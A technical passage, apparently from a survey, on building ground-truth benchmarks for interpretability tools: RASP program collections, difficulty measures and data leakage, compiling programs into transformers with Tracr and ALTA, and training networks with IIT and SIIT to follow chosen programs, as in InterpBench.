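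Compilation adds another bias. Sampling a program takes about 10 milliseconds, but compiling one with 30 instructions takes 200 milliseconds on average and sometimes never finishes. Baker stops any compilation that runs longer than 60% of the previous ones did. With 12 processes in parallel, this produced about 800,000 programs in under a day. However, the time limit discards up to 40% of the sampled programs for a reason unrelated to their quality as tasks. If programs that compile slowly tend to have variables with many possible values, the collection will have too few such programs.

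### Programs by people and language models

Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024), in *TracrBench*, object that random programs are often hard to decipher and do not correspond to realistic algorithms. They instead provide 121 programs with recognizable purposes, such as sorting a list, checking for a palindrome or swapping the first and last elements. They took most of the ideas from language models and picked the suitable ones by hand. GPT-4 then wrote correct programs for 49 of the 121 tasks, and people wrote the rest.

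Each program had to pass five checks. It had to run without errors, agree with an ordinary Python function on 1,000 inputs, pass Tracr's validator, and compile. Finally, the compiled transformer had to give the right outputs on the same 1,000 inputs. The last check matters because a correct program can still compile into an incorrect transformer.

Thurnherr and Scheurer set aside 20 programs as prompt examples and used the other 101 to test several language models. With all 20 examples in the prompt and up to five attempts per task, GPT-4 Turbo solved 57 of the 101 (56%), and Claude 3 Opus solved 46%. GPT-4 Turbo solved 96% of the same tasks in Python, so the difficulty was in RASP itself. When each task was weighted by its number of RASP operations, GPT-4 Turbo's score fell from 56% to 29%, so the programs it failed to write were about three times as long, on average, as those it got right.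 The models date from 2024, and Thurnherr and Scheurer expected later ones to do better.

Thurnherr and Scheurer do not count the types of error, but in their prompt they warn the models against making up parameters, calling functions they have not defined, averaging over several positions with `aggregate`, and using a built-in function that fills a sequence with one constant value, which prevents compilation. The prompt's sample answer, a program for the maximum of a list, contains another mistake. It applies Python's `len` to each token to get the list's length, but an element-wise operation works on one token at a time, so `len` would receive a single number and fail. Many of the models' errors probably also come from habits of ordinary programming, where the whole list is always available.

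The larger problem with asking language models for tasks is that they produce textbook ones. About four in ten of the 101 test tasks apply a fixed rule to each element separately, such as taking its sine, factorial or square root, or checking whether it is prime. Each of these needs only one `Map` in RASP. Some tasks also appear to be duplicates. "Count frequency", "count occurrences" and "histogram" have almost the same description, as do "position" and "set to index". Familiar tasks also make it easier for a tool built on a language model to guess the program. If the tool can identify from a few outputs that a network sorts, it can give the usual RASP method for sorting without examining the weights.

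Human code can be a third source. For *Measuring few-shot extrapolation and program induction*, Alet, Lopez-Contreras and colleagues cut short, self-contained pieces out of some 300,000 solutions to more than 700 programming-contest problems. This gave them more than 10,000 tasks based on code that people had written for a purpose. But the inputs and outputs are mostly small positive integers, and always answering 0 was right in 11% of test cases on the simplest tasks. A small neural network trained on those tasks scored 19%, but the only new task it solved completely was "return 0". Contest programs also use loops whose length depends on the input, which RASP does not allow, so a builder who needs compiled networks could use only some of them.

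Interpretability researchers still rely on small curated collections of programs, even though large random ones exist. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) lists two sets of RASP programs, 121 from TracrBench and 86 from Gupta and colleagues, and uses the set of 86.

### One program for each behaviour

In *The Shape of a Program*, Ghanem and Finkbeiner (2026) remove duplicates much more strictly. They study how to recover a program from traces, which for RASP are records of how the output changes as one input token takes each of its possible values. Their programs work on sequences of 16 tokens, each a number from 1 to 18. A program is either a single operation, such as shifting the sequence by two places or testing whether each token is at least 7, or a combination of two, such as their sum or maximum.

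They keep one program for each distinct, non-constant behaviour, which gives 5,816 programs for training and 2,500 for testing. Their published grammar allows 125 single operations and 6 × 120 × 120 = 86,400 combinations. If the 8,316 programs they kept cover every distinct behaviour, more than 90% of the possible programs were constants or duplicates, even though no program combines more than two operations. Many of these come from comparisons with a fixed value, since "less than 8" and "at most 7" are the same test on whole numbers. The grammar already has an operation that counts equal tokens, so it prevents one kind of duplicate by not allowing the general counting operation to use equality.

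Strict removal of duplicates also changes how common each kind of function is. If a builder samples the modulo-5 chains at random, x+3 comes up twice as often as x+4, but each counts once after deduplication. A benchmark usually needs this equal weighting, but a family of many slightly different functions can still dominate. For example, 108 of the 125 single operations in Ghanem and Finkbeiner's grammar compare a token with a constant.

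### Measures of difficulty

The simplest measure of a program's difficulty is the number of primitives it contains. Thurnherr and Scheurer found that the number of RASP operations predicted GPT-4 Turbo's failures better than the number of lines did. Their prime-number check takes several lines of Python but only one RASP operation. Most TracrBench programs have between 3 and 10 operations, and the longest has 43.

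Other measures can rank the same programs differently. Depth is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step uses the previous step's result. The shortest equivalent is the fewest primitives that can compute the same function. A builder can also count how many intermediate results the program must hold at once for later steps. The table compares four programs modulo 5. The first two use the library from the worked example, and the others add two numbers at a time.

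| Program | Primitives | Depth | Shortest equivalent | Results held at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 four times | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Double four times | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| ((a+b)+c)+d | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| (a+b)+(c+d) | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Doubling four times multiplies the input by 16 and so leaves it unchanged, although this program has as many primitives as any in the table. The last two programs compute the same function and are equally long, but (a+b)+(c+d) can finish in fewer layers if the network computes a+b and c+d in parallel. The network then has to hold both sums at once.

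The measure that matters depends on the tool. The number of primitives and the depth affect the size of the circuit a circuit finder has to locate. The number of results held at once matters for feature extractors, because each result needs room in the residual stream. For a tool that describes behaviour, the shortest equivalent is the fairest measure because it ignores padding. This measure still depends on the library, since adding 3x as a primitive would turn one of the ten two-step tasks into a one-step task.

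Longer programs are harder for a tool to work out from examples. In *Automatic Program Synthesis of Long Programs with a Learned Garbage Collector* (2018), a reimplementation of DeepCoder solved 63% of problems with programs of length 5, 11% at length 8 and 2% at length 14. The "garbage collector" is a network that decides which variables the program no longer needs, so that no more than 8 or 11 are in memory at any time. This reduces the search because the next step has fewer possible arguments.

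With a tiny library, a builder can easily find the shortest equivalent program by listing every program in order of length. Larger libraries require a search, which can miss the shortest program. *Rewrite System Showdown* (2026) compares two search methods on programs that describe three-dimensional shapes, where code that places five cubes separately can be rewritten as one loop. One method tries random changes, while the other, equality saturation, keeps many equivalent versions at once and then picks the best. Each found better programs than the other in some cases, so the result of either search is only an upper limit on the shortest length. For C-RASP, a variant of RASP based on counting, *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (2026) offers automatic methods for verifying a program and constructing a smaller one.

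Ghanem and Finkbeiner used a neural network to find unnecessary steps in RASP programs. They padded half of their programs with such steps, for example by replacing "equals c" with "at least c and at most c". Whenever the network produced a shorter program that reproduced every trace during training, they replaced the original with it. Their best version shortened 48% of the training programs, close to the half that they had padded. A shorter program could match every recorded trace but differ on other inputs, so a few of the replacements may compute something slightly different.

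Once a builder has chosen a measure, Shin and colleagues offer a way to even out the mix. Let P(v) be the share of sampled programs with difficulty v. The builder keeps each program with probability

$$g = \frac{\min_{u} P(u) + \varepsilon}{P(v) + \varepsilon},$$

where ε is a small number that trades evenness for speed. Suppose 70% of sampled programs have depth 2, 25% have depth 3 and 5% have depth 4. With ε = 0, the builder keeps 1 in 14 of the programs of depth 2, 1 in 5 of those of depth 3 and all those of depth 4. The three depths are then equally common, but 85% of the sample is gone. With ε = 0.05, the builder keeps 23% of the sample, and the shares become 41%, 37% and 22%.

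### Keeping related programs on one side of the split

A tool can get a held-out program right by memorization if a program in the development set computes the same function. Suppose a builder randomly divides the 16 modulo-5 chains into two sets of eight. Each of the three duplicated functions has an 8 in 15 chance of appearing in both sets, so on average 1.6 of the eight held-out chains compute a function from the development set. A tool that had only memorized the development set would therefore score 20% on average.

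Larger shares can hide most of a tool's weakness on new functions. If 60% of held-out tasks have twins in the training set, a tool that solves 90% of familiar functions and 30% of new ones will score 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 30% = 66%. A 60% share is realistic for randomly generated RASP programs. Thurnherr and Riesen tested their decompiler on 1,000 newly generated programs, but they describe no step for removing those with twins among the 533,000 used for training. Since about 60% of their programs had a twin, at least that share of the test programs probably did too. The decompiler's output was functionally equivalent to the original 73% of the time, but that figure doesn't measure how well it would do on new functions. The same problem is common in machine learning on ordinary code. Allamanis (2018) found in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code* that duplicates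 sometimes inflated reported scores by as much as 100%.

Removing exact duplicates is not enough, because near-duplicates can remain. None of Ghanem and Finkbeiner's 2,500 test functions appear in training, but a tool may have trained on "at least 7" and then be tested on "at least 8". Shin and colleagues show how much scores can be inflated when test and training data come from the same generator. A network that wrote Karel programs solved 73.5% of a held-out set from the generator used for its training data. It solved 27.9% of the same programs when their inputs were more evenly distributed, and 0.64% of new programs with nested loops, which were rare in training.

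Even on programs without loops or conditions, the network was unreliable. It solved 99% of those in the original held-out set, but only 16% of those with a single action, such as turning left. Every program in the original data had at least two actions, one of them a move. Suh and Timen (2020) found the same weakness in other systems and proposed generating training examples adversarially to counter it in *Creating Synthetic Datasets via Evolution for Neural Program Synthesis*.

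A better split keeps each family of programs on one side. The builder can find families by replacing every constant with a blank and grouping the programs that then look the same. Programs that share a long sub-program also belong together. To test whether a tool can handle new combinations, the builder can put programs that use only one of two chosen primitives in the development set and hold out every program that combines the two.

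In the modulo-5 example, blanking the constants gives four families: two additions, two multiplications, an addition followed by a multiplication, and the reverse. The last two share the function 2x+2, so the builder has to merge them. After the merge, seven of the ten functions that need two steps belong to the mixed family, two to the additions and one to the multiplications. The builder could develop a tool on the seven and test it on the other three, which come from only two families.

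## Compiling a program directly into transformer weights

A builder who has a set of programs next needs networks that run them. One way is to calculate every weight from the program, without any training. An ordinary compiler translates code into instructions for a processor. Tracr, the compiler that Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, translates a RASP program into the weights of a transformer. Besides the program, it needs a list of permitted tokens and a maximum input length. It then works in six steps:

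1. Build a graph of the program's variables, with arrows showing which variables depend on which.
2. Work out the values each variable can take.
3. Translate each operation separately into an attention head or an MLP.
4. Assign these components to layers, so that every value exists before another component needs it.
5. Give each variable its own dimensions of the residual stream, and stack the components in order.
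6. Write everything out as ordinary weight matrices.

### The compiled frac_prevs network

The three-line program `frac_prevs` computes the fraction of tokens so far that are x. In its graph, `is_x` depends on `tokens`, `prevs` depends on `indices`, and `frac_prevs` depends on both `is_x` and `prevs`.

Lindner and colleagues compiled this program into a network with a 14-dimensional residual stream. Twelve dimensions hold the inputs: six for the token (x, a, b, c, a start marker and a padding marker), five for the position, and one that always contains 1. The token and position are categorical, so each has a 1 in the dimension for its value and 0 in its other dimensions. The last two dimensions hold the numerical variables `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. The selector `prevs` takes up no dimensions because it becomes an attention pattern.

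An MLP computes `is_x`. If $t_x$ is the number in the dimension for the token x, the MLP only has to write

$$\text{is\_x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(t_x),$$

which is 1 at every x and 0 elsewhere.

An attention head computes `frac_prevs`. The head needs one matrix to decide where each position reads from and another to decide what it copies. For the first, Tracr turns the condition in `prevs` into a table of scores, with a row for each reading position and a column for each position it might read:

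$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0&0\\1&1&0&0&0\\1&1&1&0&0\\1&1&1&1&0\\1&1&1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The start marker gets a score of ½ in every row. Tracr multiplies all the scores by 100, and the head converts them into attention weights with the softmax function, which takes the exponential of each score and divides by the total. For the input x, a, c, x, b, position 3 (the second x) gives scores of 100 to positions 0 to 3, 50 to the start marker and 0 to position 4. The weight on each selected position is

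$$\frac{e^{100}}{4e^{100} + e^{50} + e^{0}} \approx \frac{1}{4},$$

and the start marker gets about $5 \times 10^{-23}$. The second matrix copies `is_x` into the dimension for `frac_prevs`, so the head writes (1 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = ½.

In each transformer layer, attention runs before the MLP. The head uses `is_x`, which an MLP has to compute first, so the network needs two layers, with the head in the second. The first layer's attention and the second layer's MLP do nothing. The table shows how the residual stream at position 3 changes.

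| Dimensions | Input | After first-layer MLP | After second-layer attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token: x, a, b, c, start, padding | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Position: 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| `is_x` | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| `frac_prevs` | 0 | 0 | ½ |

The bracket program also compiles to two layers, because the second layer's MLP can do the subtraction. Tracr translates each operation separately, so it uses two heads for the two averages rather than one shared head. A tool's answer about where an operation happens is correct if it matches where the compiler put it, even if a smaller network could run the same program.

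### What the compiler guarantees

A compiled network comes with all four kinds of ground truth. The builder knows the network's behaviour and algorithm from the program, the location of each step from the layer assignment, and the features from the labels on the dimensions. No two variables share dimensions anywhere in the network, so they cannot interfere with each other.

An experimenter can use these labels to predict the result of any intervention. Suppose the experimenter runs the network on x, a, c, x, b and, after the first layer, replaces `is_x` at position 0 with its value from an input that starts with a. The outputs should change from 1, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖ to 0, 0, 0, ¼, ⅕. Replacing the token dimensions at position 0 at the same point should change nothing, because no later component uses them to recognize an x.

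This makes the network a good test for probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property from a network's internal values. After the first layer, a probe can predict whether a token is x from either the token dimensions or `is_x`, but only `is_x` affects the output. A probe that relies on the token dimensions is therefore using information that the network no longer uses.

Compiling also makes it easy to build networks that do the same task in different ways. For *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, while two count to find duplicates. They compiled each program into a transformer and retrained it into 100 variants. They then tested a measure of whether two networks use the same algorithm,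 based on how similar their internal values are. Different sorting programs scored 0.43 against each other on average, but only 0.01 against the counting programs. They could check whether the low score was correct only because they knew the programs.

The guarantee covers only the tokens and lengths chosen at compilation, and only the RASP features that Tracr supports. Tracr rejects most unsupported programs, but a few compile without warning into networks that give wrong answers. This can happen when an attention head selects two positions and copies a categorical value. If the positions contain a and c, the head writes ½ in the dimension for each letter, and the resulting vector doesn't represent any letter.

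Another cause is Tracr's second step, which infers the values each variable can take. Lindner and colleagues intend this step to find every possible value, and perhaps some that never occur. For averages, however, the released code divides only 0 and 1 by each possible length. It lists six values for `frac_prevs` (0, ⅕, ¼, ⅓, ½ and 1) and misses five others, including ⅔. `frac_prevs` itself is still correct, because the head computes the average directly. But a later MLP that tested whether the fraction is above 0.6 would have no entry for ⅔ in its table and could treat it as ½. It is therefore worth running every compiled network against its program, as TracrBench does.

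### Size, depth and attention

Compiled networks grow quickly with the vocabulary. With V permitted tokens and a maximum length of N, `frac_prevs` needs V + N + 5 dimensions. At GPT-2 small's vocabulary size and maximum length (50,257 tokens and 1,024 positions), it would need 51,286 dimensions, compared with 768 in GPT-2 small. Tracr also reserves a variable's dimensions in every layer, even after the last step that needs them.

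MLPs can grow even faster. To combine two categorical variables, Tracr makes a lookup table with an entry for every pair of values, so two variables with 100 values each need 10,000 entries. That is probably why Thurnherr and Riesen found programs with several such operations so slow to compile.

Tracr also makes some networks deeper than they need to be. Finding the smallest arrangement of components is a hard search problem, so Tracr uses simple rules based on the longest chain of steps leading to each component. Suppose a program copies the previous token and looks it up in a table, looks up the current token in another table, and then combines the two results. Tracr uses three layers for this, but two would be enough, since the first layer's MLP could do both lookups after its attention had copied the previous token. The extra depth matters when a builder measures a task's difficulty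 by the number of layers.

Tracr requires a start marker so that a head has a position to attend to when a selector picks none. In that case, every other position scores 0 and the marker scores ½ (50 after scaling), so the marker receives almost all the attention. DeepMind's documentation explains that without the marker, the head would spread its attention evenly over all positions, as if the selector had picked every one. To count selected positions, Tracr raises the marker's score to 1 so that the head always includes it.

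By default, RASP lets each position read from later ones. Most language models use causal masking, which prevents this. Tracr can compile causal networks, but the mask changes what some programs compute. `frac_prevs` becomes simpler because the mask already excludes later positions. The usual program for finding the input's length stops working because each position can count only the tokens up to its own. Reversing a list in place becomes impossible because the first position would have to read the last token.

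Tracr also leaves out layer normalization, the rescaling step in ordinary transformers. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) notes that many current language models lack the constant terms that Tracr uses in its MLPs and encode positions differently. A tool that depends on these details may need changes before it can run on a Tracr network.

### Why compiled weights are too easy to read

Gupta and colleagues object that compiled networks differ greatly from trained ones. In a compiled network, most weights and activations (the values inside the network as it runs) are zero, no features are in superposition, and each task uses only a small part of the available activations. In the `frac_prevs` head, for example, each of the two matrices has 196 entries when written out for all 14 dimensions, but the one that sets the attention scores has only 16 non-zero entries, and the one that copies `is_x` has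 only one.

A tool could find the circuit for `frac_prevs` by listing the components whose weights are not all zero. This gives exactly the right MLP and head without running the network or analyzing what it computes. The method would fail on a trained network, where practically every component has non-zero weights.

Compiled networks also make features easier to extract. Each feature lies along one dimension, or a few neighbouring ones, so a tool that treats every dimension as a feature will appear to work very well. Lindner and colleagues point out that rotating the residual stream would hide the features from such a tool. The builder multiplies everything written to the stream by a rotation matrix and everything read from it by the inverse, which leaves the output unchanged. Rotation does not hide the idle components, though, because their weights are all zero and stay zero.

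Compiled and trained networks also differ in tests of circuit finders. Gupta and colleagues ran ACDC on compiled networks, ordinarily trained networks and networks retrained to follow the compiled programs. In each network, they ablated the components ACDC had rejected and measured the remaining accuracy. Across 11 tasks, the results for ordinarily trained networks correlated more strongly with the results for retrained networks than with those for compiled ones.

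Lindner and colleagues recommend treating compiled networks as a "minimum bar" for interpretability tools. A circuit finder that misses one of the two working components in `frac_prevs` has a serious problem, but finding both doesn't guarantee that it will work on a trained network. Failure can also be misleading if a tool relies on something that compiled networks lack, such as the overlapping features that a sparse autoencoder is meant to separate.

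### Squeezing the residual stream

Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled networks more realistic by compressing their residual streams. They added a matrix W with 14 rows and d columns, where d is the smaller number of dimensions they wanted. Every component's output passes through W before it enters the stream, and every component reads the stream through the transpose of W. All the original weights stay fixed, and only W is trained, to reduce the sum of two errors:

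$$\text{error in the final output} \;+\; \sum_{i} \left(h_i - \hat h_i\right)^2.$$

Here $h_i$ is the output of layer $i$ in the original network and $\hat h_i$ is the corresponding output in the compressed one. The second term pushes the compressed network to keep the original's intermediate values as well as its answers. Each run took between one and four hours on two processor cores.

The `frac_prevs` network performed essentially as well with 6 dimensions as with 14, and became less accurate below 6. To see what W had learned, Lindner and colleagues examined a version with 8 dimensions. The token x, `is_x` and `frac_prevs` mostly had separate directions. The tokens a, b and c were no longer represented, because the program only checks whether a token is x. Principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the data vary most, did not distinguish relevant tokens from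 irrelevant ones, because an irrelevant token can vary as much as a relevant one.

The five positions were in superposition. If the directions for positions 0 and 3 have length 1 and a dot product of 0.3, a component that checks for position 0 will read 0.3 instead of 0 when the token is at position 3. The network can tolerate some of this interference because a token has only one position, so the errors from different positions never add up. Earlier work on very small networks had found the same pattern, in which features that rarely occur together share space. The compiled network also showed a new pattern, in which the directions for the token x and `is_x` partly overlapped, apparently because they carry nearly the same information.

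A second program, `sort_unique`, showed that compression can make the ground truth invalid. It sorts a list with no repeats by computing each number's target position and then moving the number there. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's, where 1 means the same direction. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to how the networks encode the target position. The compiled network gives each possible position its own dimension, while the compressed one seemed to store the position as a single number. A feature extractor that correctly reported this number would score lower against the compiler's labels, so anyone who compresses a network for this purpose has to check every layer, not just the final output.

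Compression doesn't solve the problem of idle components either. The first attention layer of `frac_prevs` outputs zeros, which are still zeros after being multiplied by W. Gupta and colleagues give this as a reason for preferring to train new networks. Baker shows how to merge W into the other weights. The resulting network is smaller and has fewer zeros in its working components, but its idle components are still all zero. Only training the components themselves can fill them with realistic weights.

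### Later compilers

Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024) designed ALTA, a language and compiler that supports loops. A RASP program has a fixed number of steps, and Tracr builds separate components for each step. ALTA reuses the same weights in every layer, so each layer is one pass through a loop. The network can stop when a chosen variable shows that it has finished.

One ALTA program checks whether a list of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. Each position starts with its own digit, and only the first position starts as done. In each layer, any unfinished position whose left neighbour is done combines its digit with the neighbour's result, giving 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. For 1, 0, 1, the values become 1, 1, 1 after the first layer and 1, 1, 0 after the second. The final 0 means that the number of 1s is even. This network is an unusual test for circuit finders because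 one head does a different step in each layer, so locating a step correctly means identifying both the layer and the head.

ALTA also avoids Tracr's largest lookup tables. A builder can describe an MLP as a list of rules, each of which applies when certain variables have certain values, and the compiled MLP needs only one hidden unit per rule. For example, a network that recognizes 1,000 five-letter words, stored one letter per variable, needs 1,000 rules, while a table of every combination would need 26⁵ (about 11.9 million) entries. Shaw and colleagues used such rules to compile a program for SCAN, a benchmark that turns commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The program's variables have more than 10⁶⁰ possible combinations of values, yet the network has fewer than 2,000 hidden units in its MLP and gets every example right. But the network can need up to 512 layers because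 the program breaks the task into many small steps.

ALTA doesn't make the weights more realistic. Its attention is still all-or-nothing, it has no layer normalization, and it has little support for numerical calculations or probabilities. Shaw and colleagues suggest using it to test interpretability tools but do not try this.

Tracr's large attention scores only approximate RASP's all-or-nothing selectors. *Counting Like Transformers* (2024) defines a more restricted variant of RASP that compiles exactly into a transformer with ordinary softmax attention. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) mentions another alternative, PSL, which can in principle express any computation. But *The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey of compilers and language models, concludes that program size and the range of operations that can be compiled are still seriously limited.

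Other projects put compiled circuits inside existing language models. *A CPU Inside an LLM* does this without training, and fewer than 0.06% of the weights it adds are non-zero. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) describes compilers that build a processor into a version of Qwen3.5, and extends one of them to insert the calculations of a small trained network. In principle, such a model could test whether a tool can find a known circuit among ordinary weights. The builder would know where the inserted part is and what algorithm it runs, but not what algorithms the rest of the model uses. The insertion might also be easy to spot, since *LM2* puts it in extra layers and *A CPU Inside an LLM* makes it extremely sparse.

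Language models have also begun to write weights. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), several models received the description and source code of a game and wrote the weights of a small network to play it. They appear to have planned a strategy from simple rules and then chosen weights to carry it out. One network has 815 non-zero weights out of 20,486 (4%) and uses 6 of the 32 units in its first layer, so interpretability tools could take the same shortcuts on it as on Tracr's networks. Some models also wrote design notes describing what each unit is supposed to compute. No compiler guarantees that these descriptions are correct, so a builder would have to confirm them by intervening on the units before using the notes as ground truth.

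## Training a network to follow a chosen program

Compiled weights are too easy to read, and nobody knows which algorithm an ordinarily trained network runs. Training under constraints avoids both problems. The builder starts from random weights and uses gradient descent, as in ordinary training, but also penalizes the network whenever its internal values don't function as the program's variables. This produces a semi-synthetic transformer, whose weights come from training but carry out an algorithm the builder chose.

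### Interchange Intervention Training

A team led by Atticus Geiger introduced Interchange Intervention Training (IIT) in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*. It turns the interchange intervention from a test into a source of training examples. The builder first draws up a map, written Π, that assigns each program variable V to a part of the network, Π(V). A training step then goes like this:

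1. Draw two inputs, a base b and a source s, and choose a variable V.
2. Run the program on b, but give V the value it has on s. The program's output is the correct answer for this step.
3. Run the network on s and record the values in Π(V). Then run it on b with those values swapped in.
4. Adjust the weights to bring the network's output closer to the program's.

Let IntInv(M, b, s, V) stand for the output of M on the base b when V takes its value from the source s. For a program P and a network N, the loss that training reduces is

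$$L_{\text{match}} = \sum_{b,s} \mathrm{Loss}\big(\mathrm{IntInv}(P, b, s, V),\ \mathrm{IntInv}(N, b, s, \Pi(V))\big).$$

For tasks with a fixed set of answers, the loss is usually cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct answer. For numerical outputs, it is the squared error. Because the network computes the swapped values itself, each training step adjusts the weights in the layers before the swap using error passed back through both the base run and the source run.

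One such step fixes the small network that computes "and", which passed only 81.25% of its interventions. The network has two internal values, $h_1 = 0.45x_1 + 0.05x_2$ and $h_2 = 0.05x_1 + 0.5x_2$, where true counts as 1 and false as 0, and it outputs true if their sum is more than 1. When the base is (false, true), the source is (true, false) and the first variable comes from the source, the program computes "true and true" and returns true. The network adds 0.45 from the source to 0.5 from the base, gets 0.95 and outputs false. No ordinary input produces these two internal values together, so ordinary training never tests the combination. One IIT update on this pair raises the two main weights to about 0.50 and 0.55 and lowers the threshold to about 0.95. The same intervention then gives a sum of about 1.08, and the network passes all 32 interventions.

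Larger networks can also behave correctly without following the right algorithm. Geiger's team trained BERT, an older language model, to label the logical relation between two sentences. When they added training examples made by swapping phrases between sentences, BERT's answers became perfect, but its interchange intervention accuracy stayed very low. With IIT, both reached nearly 100%, as long as the team assigned the program's variable to layer 6 or later. Earlier layers gave worse results, perhaps because the information needed for the variable was not yet available there. The choice of where to place a step in the network therefore affects how well the training works.

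### Parts of the network outside the map

If the IIT loss is zero, swapping any assigned part has the same effect in the network as in the program. But IIT never swaps the parts that the map leaves out. Gupta and colleagues illustrate the problem with a program that computes 3x + 2 and a network with three parts, only one of which belongs to the circuit.

Suppose the assigned part A computes 3x, the unassigned parts B and C compute x + 2 and −x, and the network adds all three, so it always returns the correct answer, 3x + 2. For x = 1, it returns 3 + 3 − 1 = 5. Replacing A's output with its value from a run with x = 4 gives 12 + 3 − 1 = 14. The program also returns 12 + 2 = 14, so the network passes every test that IIT applies. But replacing B's output with its value from the run with x = 4 gives 3 + 6 − 1 = 8, although B is supposed to be irrelevant. A circuit finder that reported B would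 be right about the network but wrong according to the builder's answer key.

Strict Interchange Intervention Training (SIIT) adds a penalty for this. At each step, the builder also swaps an unassigned part U and trains the network to keep its output unchanged:

$$L_{\text{strict}} = \sum_{b,s} \mathrm{Loss}\big(y_b,\ \mathrm{IntInv}(N, b, s, U)\big),$$

where $y_b$ is the correct output for the base. In the example, swapping B changes the output from 5 to 8, so the squared error is 9. A third loss, on ordinary runs without any swap, keeps the network's behaviour correct:

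$$L_{\text{behaviour}} = \sum_{b} \mathrm{Loss}\big(y_b,\ N(b)\big).$$

Gupta and colleagues also considered blocking the gradients outside the circuit or freezing the weights there. Neither worked as well as the strictness loss, possibly because unassigned parts start with random weights and keep adding noise to a small residual stream. The strictness loss made some of these parts' outputs much smaller.

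### One training step on the addition example

Take the network that computes (a+b)+c modulo 5, with the base (1,2,3) and the source (4,1,0). Suppose its first layer also has a spare head that the map leaves unassigned. The table gives the output that training requires after each swap.

| Part taken from the source | Required output | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, or 1 modulo 5 |
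| First-layer head that copies a | 4 | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, or 4 modulo 5 |
| First-layer MLP that computes a+b | 3 | 4 + 1 = 5, or 0 modulo 5, and 0 + 3 = 3 |
| Spare first-layer head | 1 | The spare head should not matter |

Suppose this step draws the MLP for the matched intervention and the spare head for the strictness test. Early in training, the network might give a probability of 0.9 to the answer 1 on the ordinary run, 0.2 to the answer 3 after the MLP swap, and 0.5 to the answer 1 after the spare head's swap. The cross-entropy losses are 0.11, 1.61 and 0.69. If the strictness loss has a weight of 0.4 and the others a weight of 1, the total is 0.11 + 1.61 + 0.28 = 2.0. Most of the total comes from the MLP swap, so the update mainly pushes the network to read a+b from the MLP's output. The strictness loss has a smaller effect, making the output depend less on the spare head.

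When Gupta and colleagues varied the strictness weight on four tasks, setting it to half the other weights worked best on average. With lower values, unassigned parts of the network affected the output more often, and with higher values, the network matched the program's variables less reliably. Accuracy also depended on the random starting point. When they trained networks for seven tasks from different starting points, the standard deviation of accuracy on each kind of test averaged 7 to 9 percentage points after 20 passes through the data.

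### How Gupta and colleagues built InterpBench

InterpBench contains 86 networks trained with SIIT, 85 of them from RASP programs and one for indirect object identification. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the RASP programs, and the other 59 come from TracrBench. (A later count by other researchers gives 84 RASP networks and two for indirect objects. The program that removes consecutive duplicates appears in two of InterpBench's task lists, which probably explains the difference.)

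Gupta and colleagues first compile each program with Tracr. The compiled network serves as the program P in the formulas, so its heads and MLPs are the variables. The new network has the same number of layers but up to four heads per layer, while compiled networks usually have one or two. Each compiled head corresponds to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new network, leaving the other heads spare, and each compiled MLP corresponds to the MLP in that layer. Gupta and colleagues also halve the size of each head. The residual stream has as many dimensions as all the heads in a layer combined, and the MLP is four times as wide as the stream.

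For each of the 16 networks in their main evaluation, Gupta and colleagues drew between 20,000 and 120,000 random inputs and ran the compiled network to get the correct outputs. They trained each new network until it scored 100% on interchange intervention accuracy and on a strict version of it, both measured on separate validation inputs. The strict version measures how often swapping an unassigned part leaves the output unchanged. Training usually took 1 to 8 hours on a single graphics processor, while compiling a typical program took less than a second.

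Gupta and colleagues changed the method for the other 69 RASP networks. The original version updates the weights separately for each of the three losses, while the new one adds the losses and makes a single update, which is more stable. The strictness test is also harder because it selects each unassigned part with a probability of 50% and swaps all the selected parts together. The original test swaps only one part at a time, which lets a network learn backup behaviour, where one unassigned part becomes active to make up for a change in another. Not all of the later networks reach 100% strict accuracy. The one that counts how often each token occurs, for example, reaches 99.6%.

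### The indirect-object network

In the indirect-object task about Mary, John and the drink, the answer is the name that occurs only once. Researchers had to search by hand to find a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small, and Gupta and colleagues turned a simplified version into a program with three steps. The duplicate-token step finds where the repeated name first occurs, or returns −1 if no name is repeated. The inhibition step passes the repeated name to the name-mover step, which raises the scores of all other names.

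The network that runs this program has six layers with four heads each and a residual stream of 64 dimensions. Gupta and colleagues assigned each step to a whole layer, so the location of each step is known less precisely than in their RASP networks. If a tool identifies the right layer but the wrong head, we cannot use this ground truth to detect the error.

Swapping an assigned part changes the network's answer between 48% and 100% of the time, while swapping an unassigned part does so at most 0.1% of the time. Gupta and colleagues ran the same test on GPT-2 small with 10,000 sentences, using the circuit that earlier tool comparisons had treated as correct. Parts inside that circuit had an average effect of only 2.8%, compared with 0.9% for parts outside it, and some parts outside had larger effects than some inside. The researchers left out the first layer's MLP, which has an effect of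 99.9% but which the original study had not examined. GPT-2 may spread the task over redundant parts, which would explain the small effects. Even so, the hand-found circuit is a doubtful standard for judging tools, unlike the trained network's assigned circuit, which at least passes this test.

### Whether the networks follow their programs

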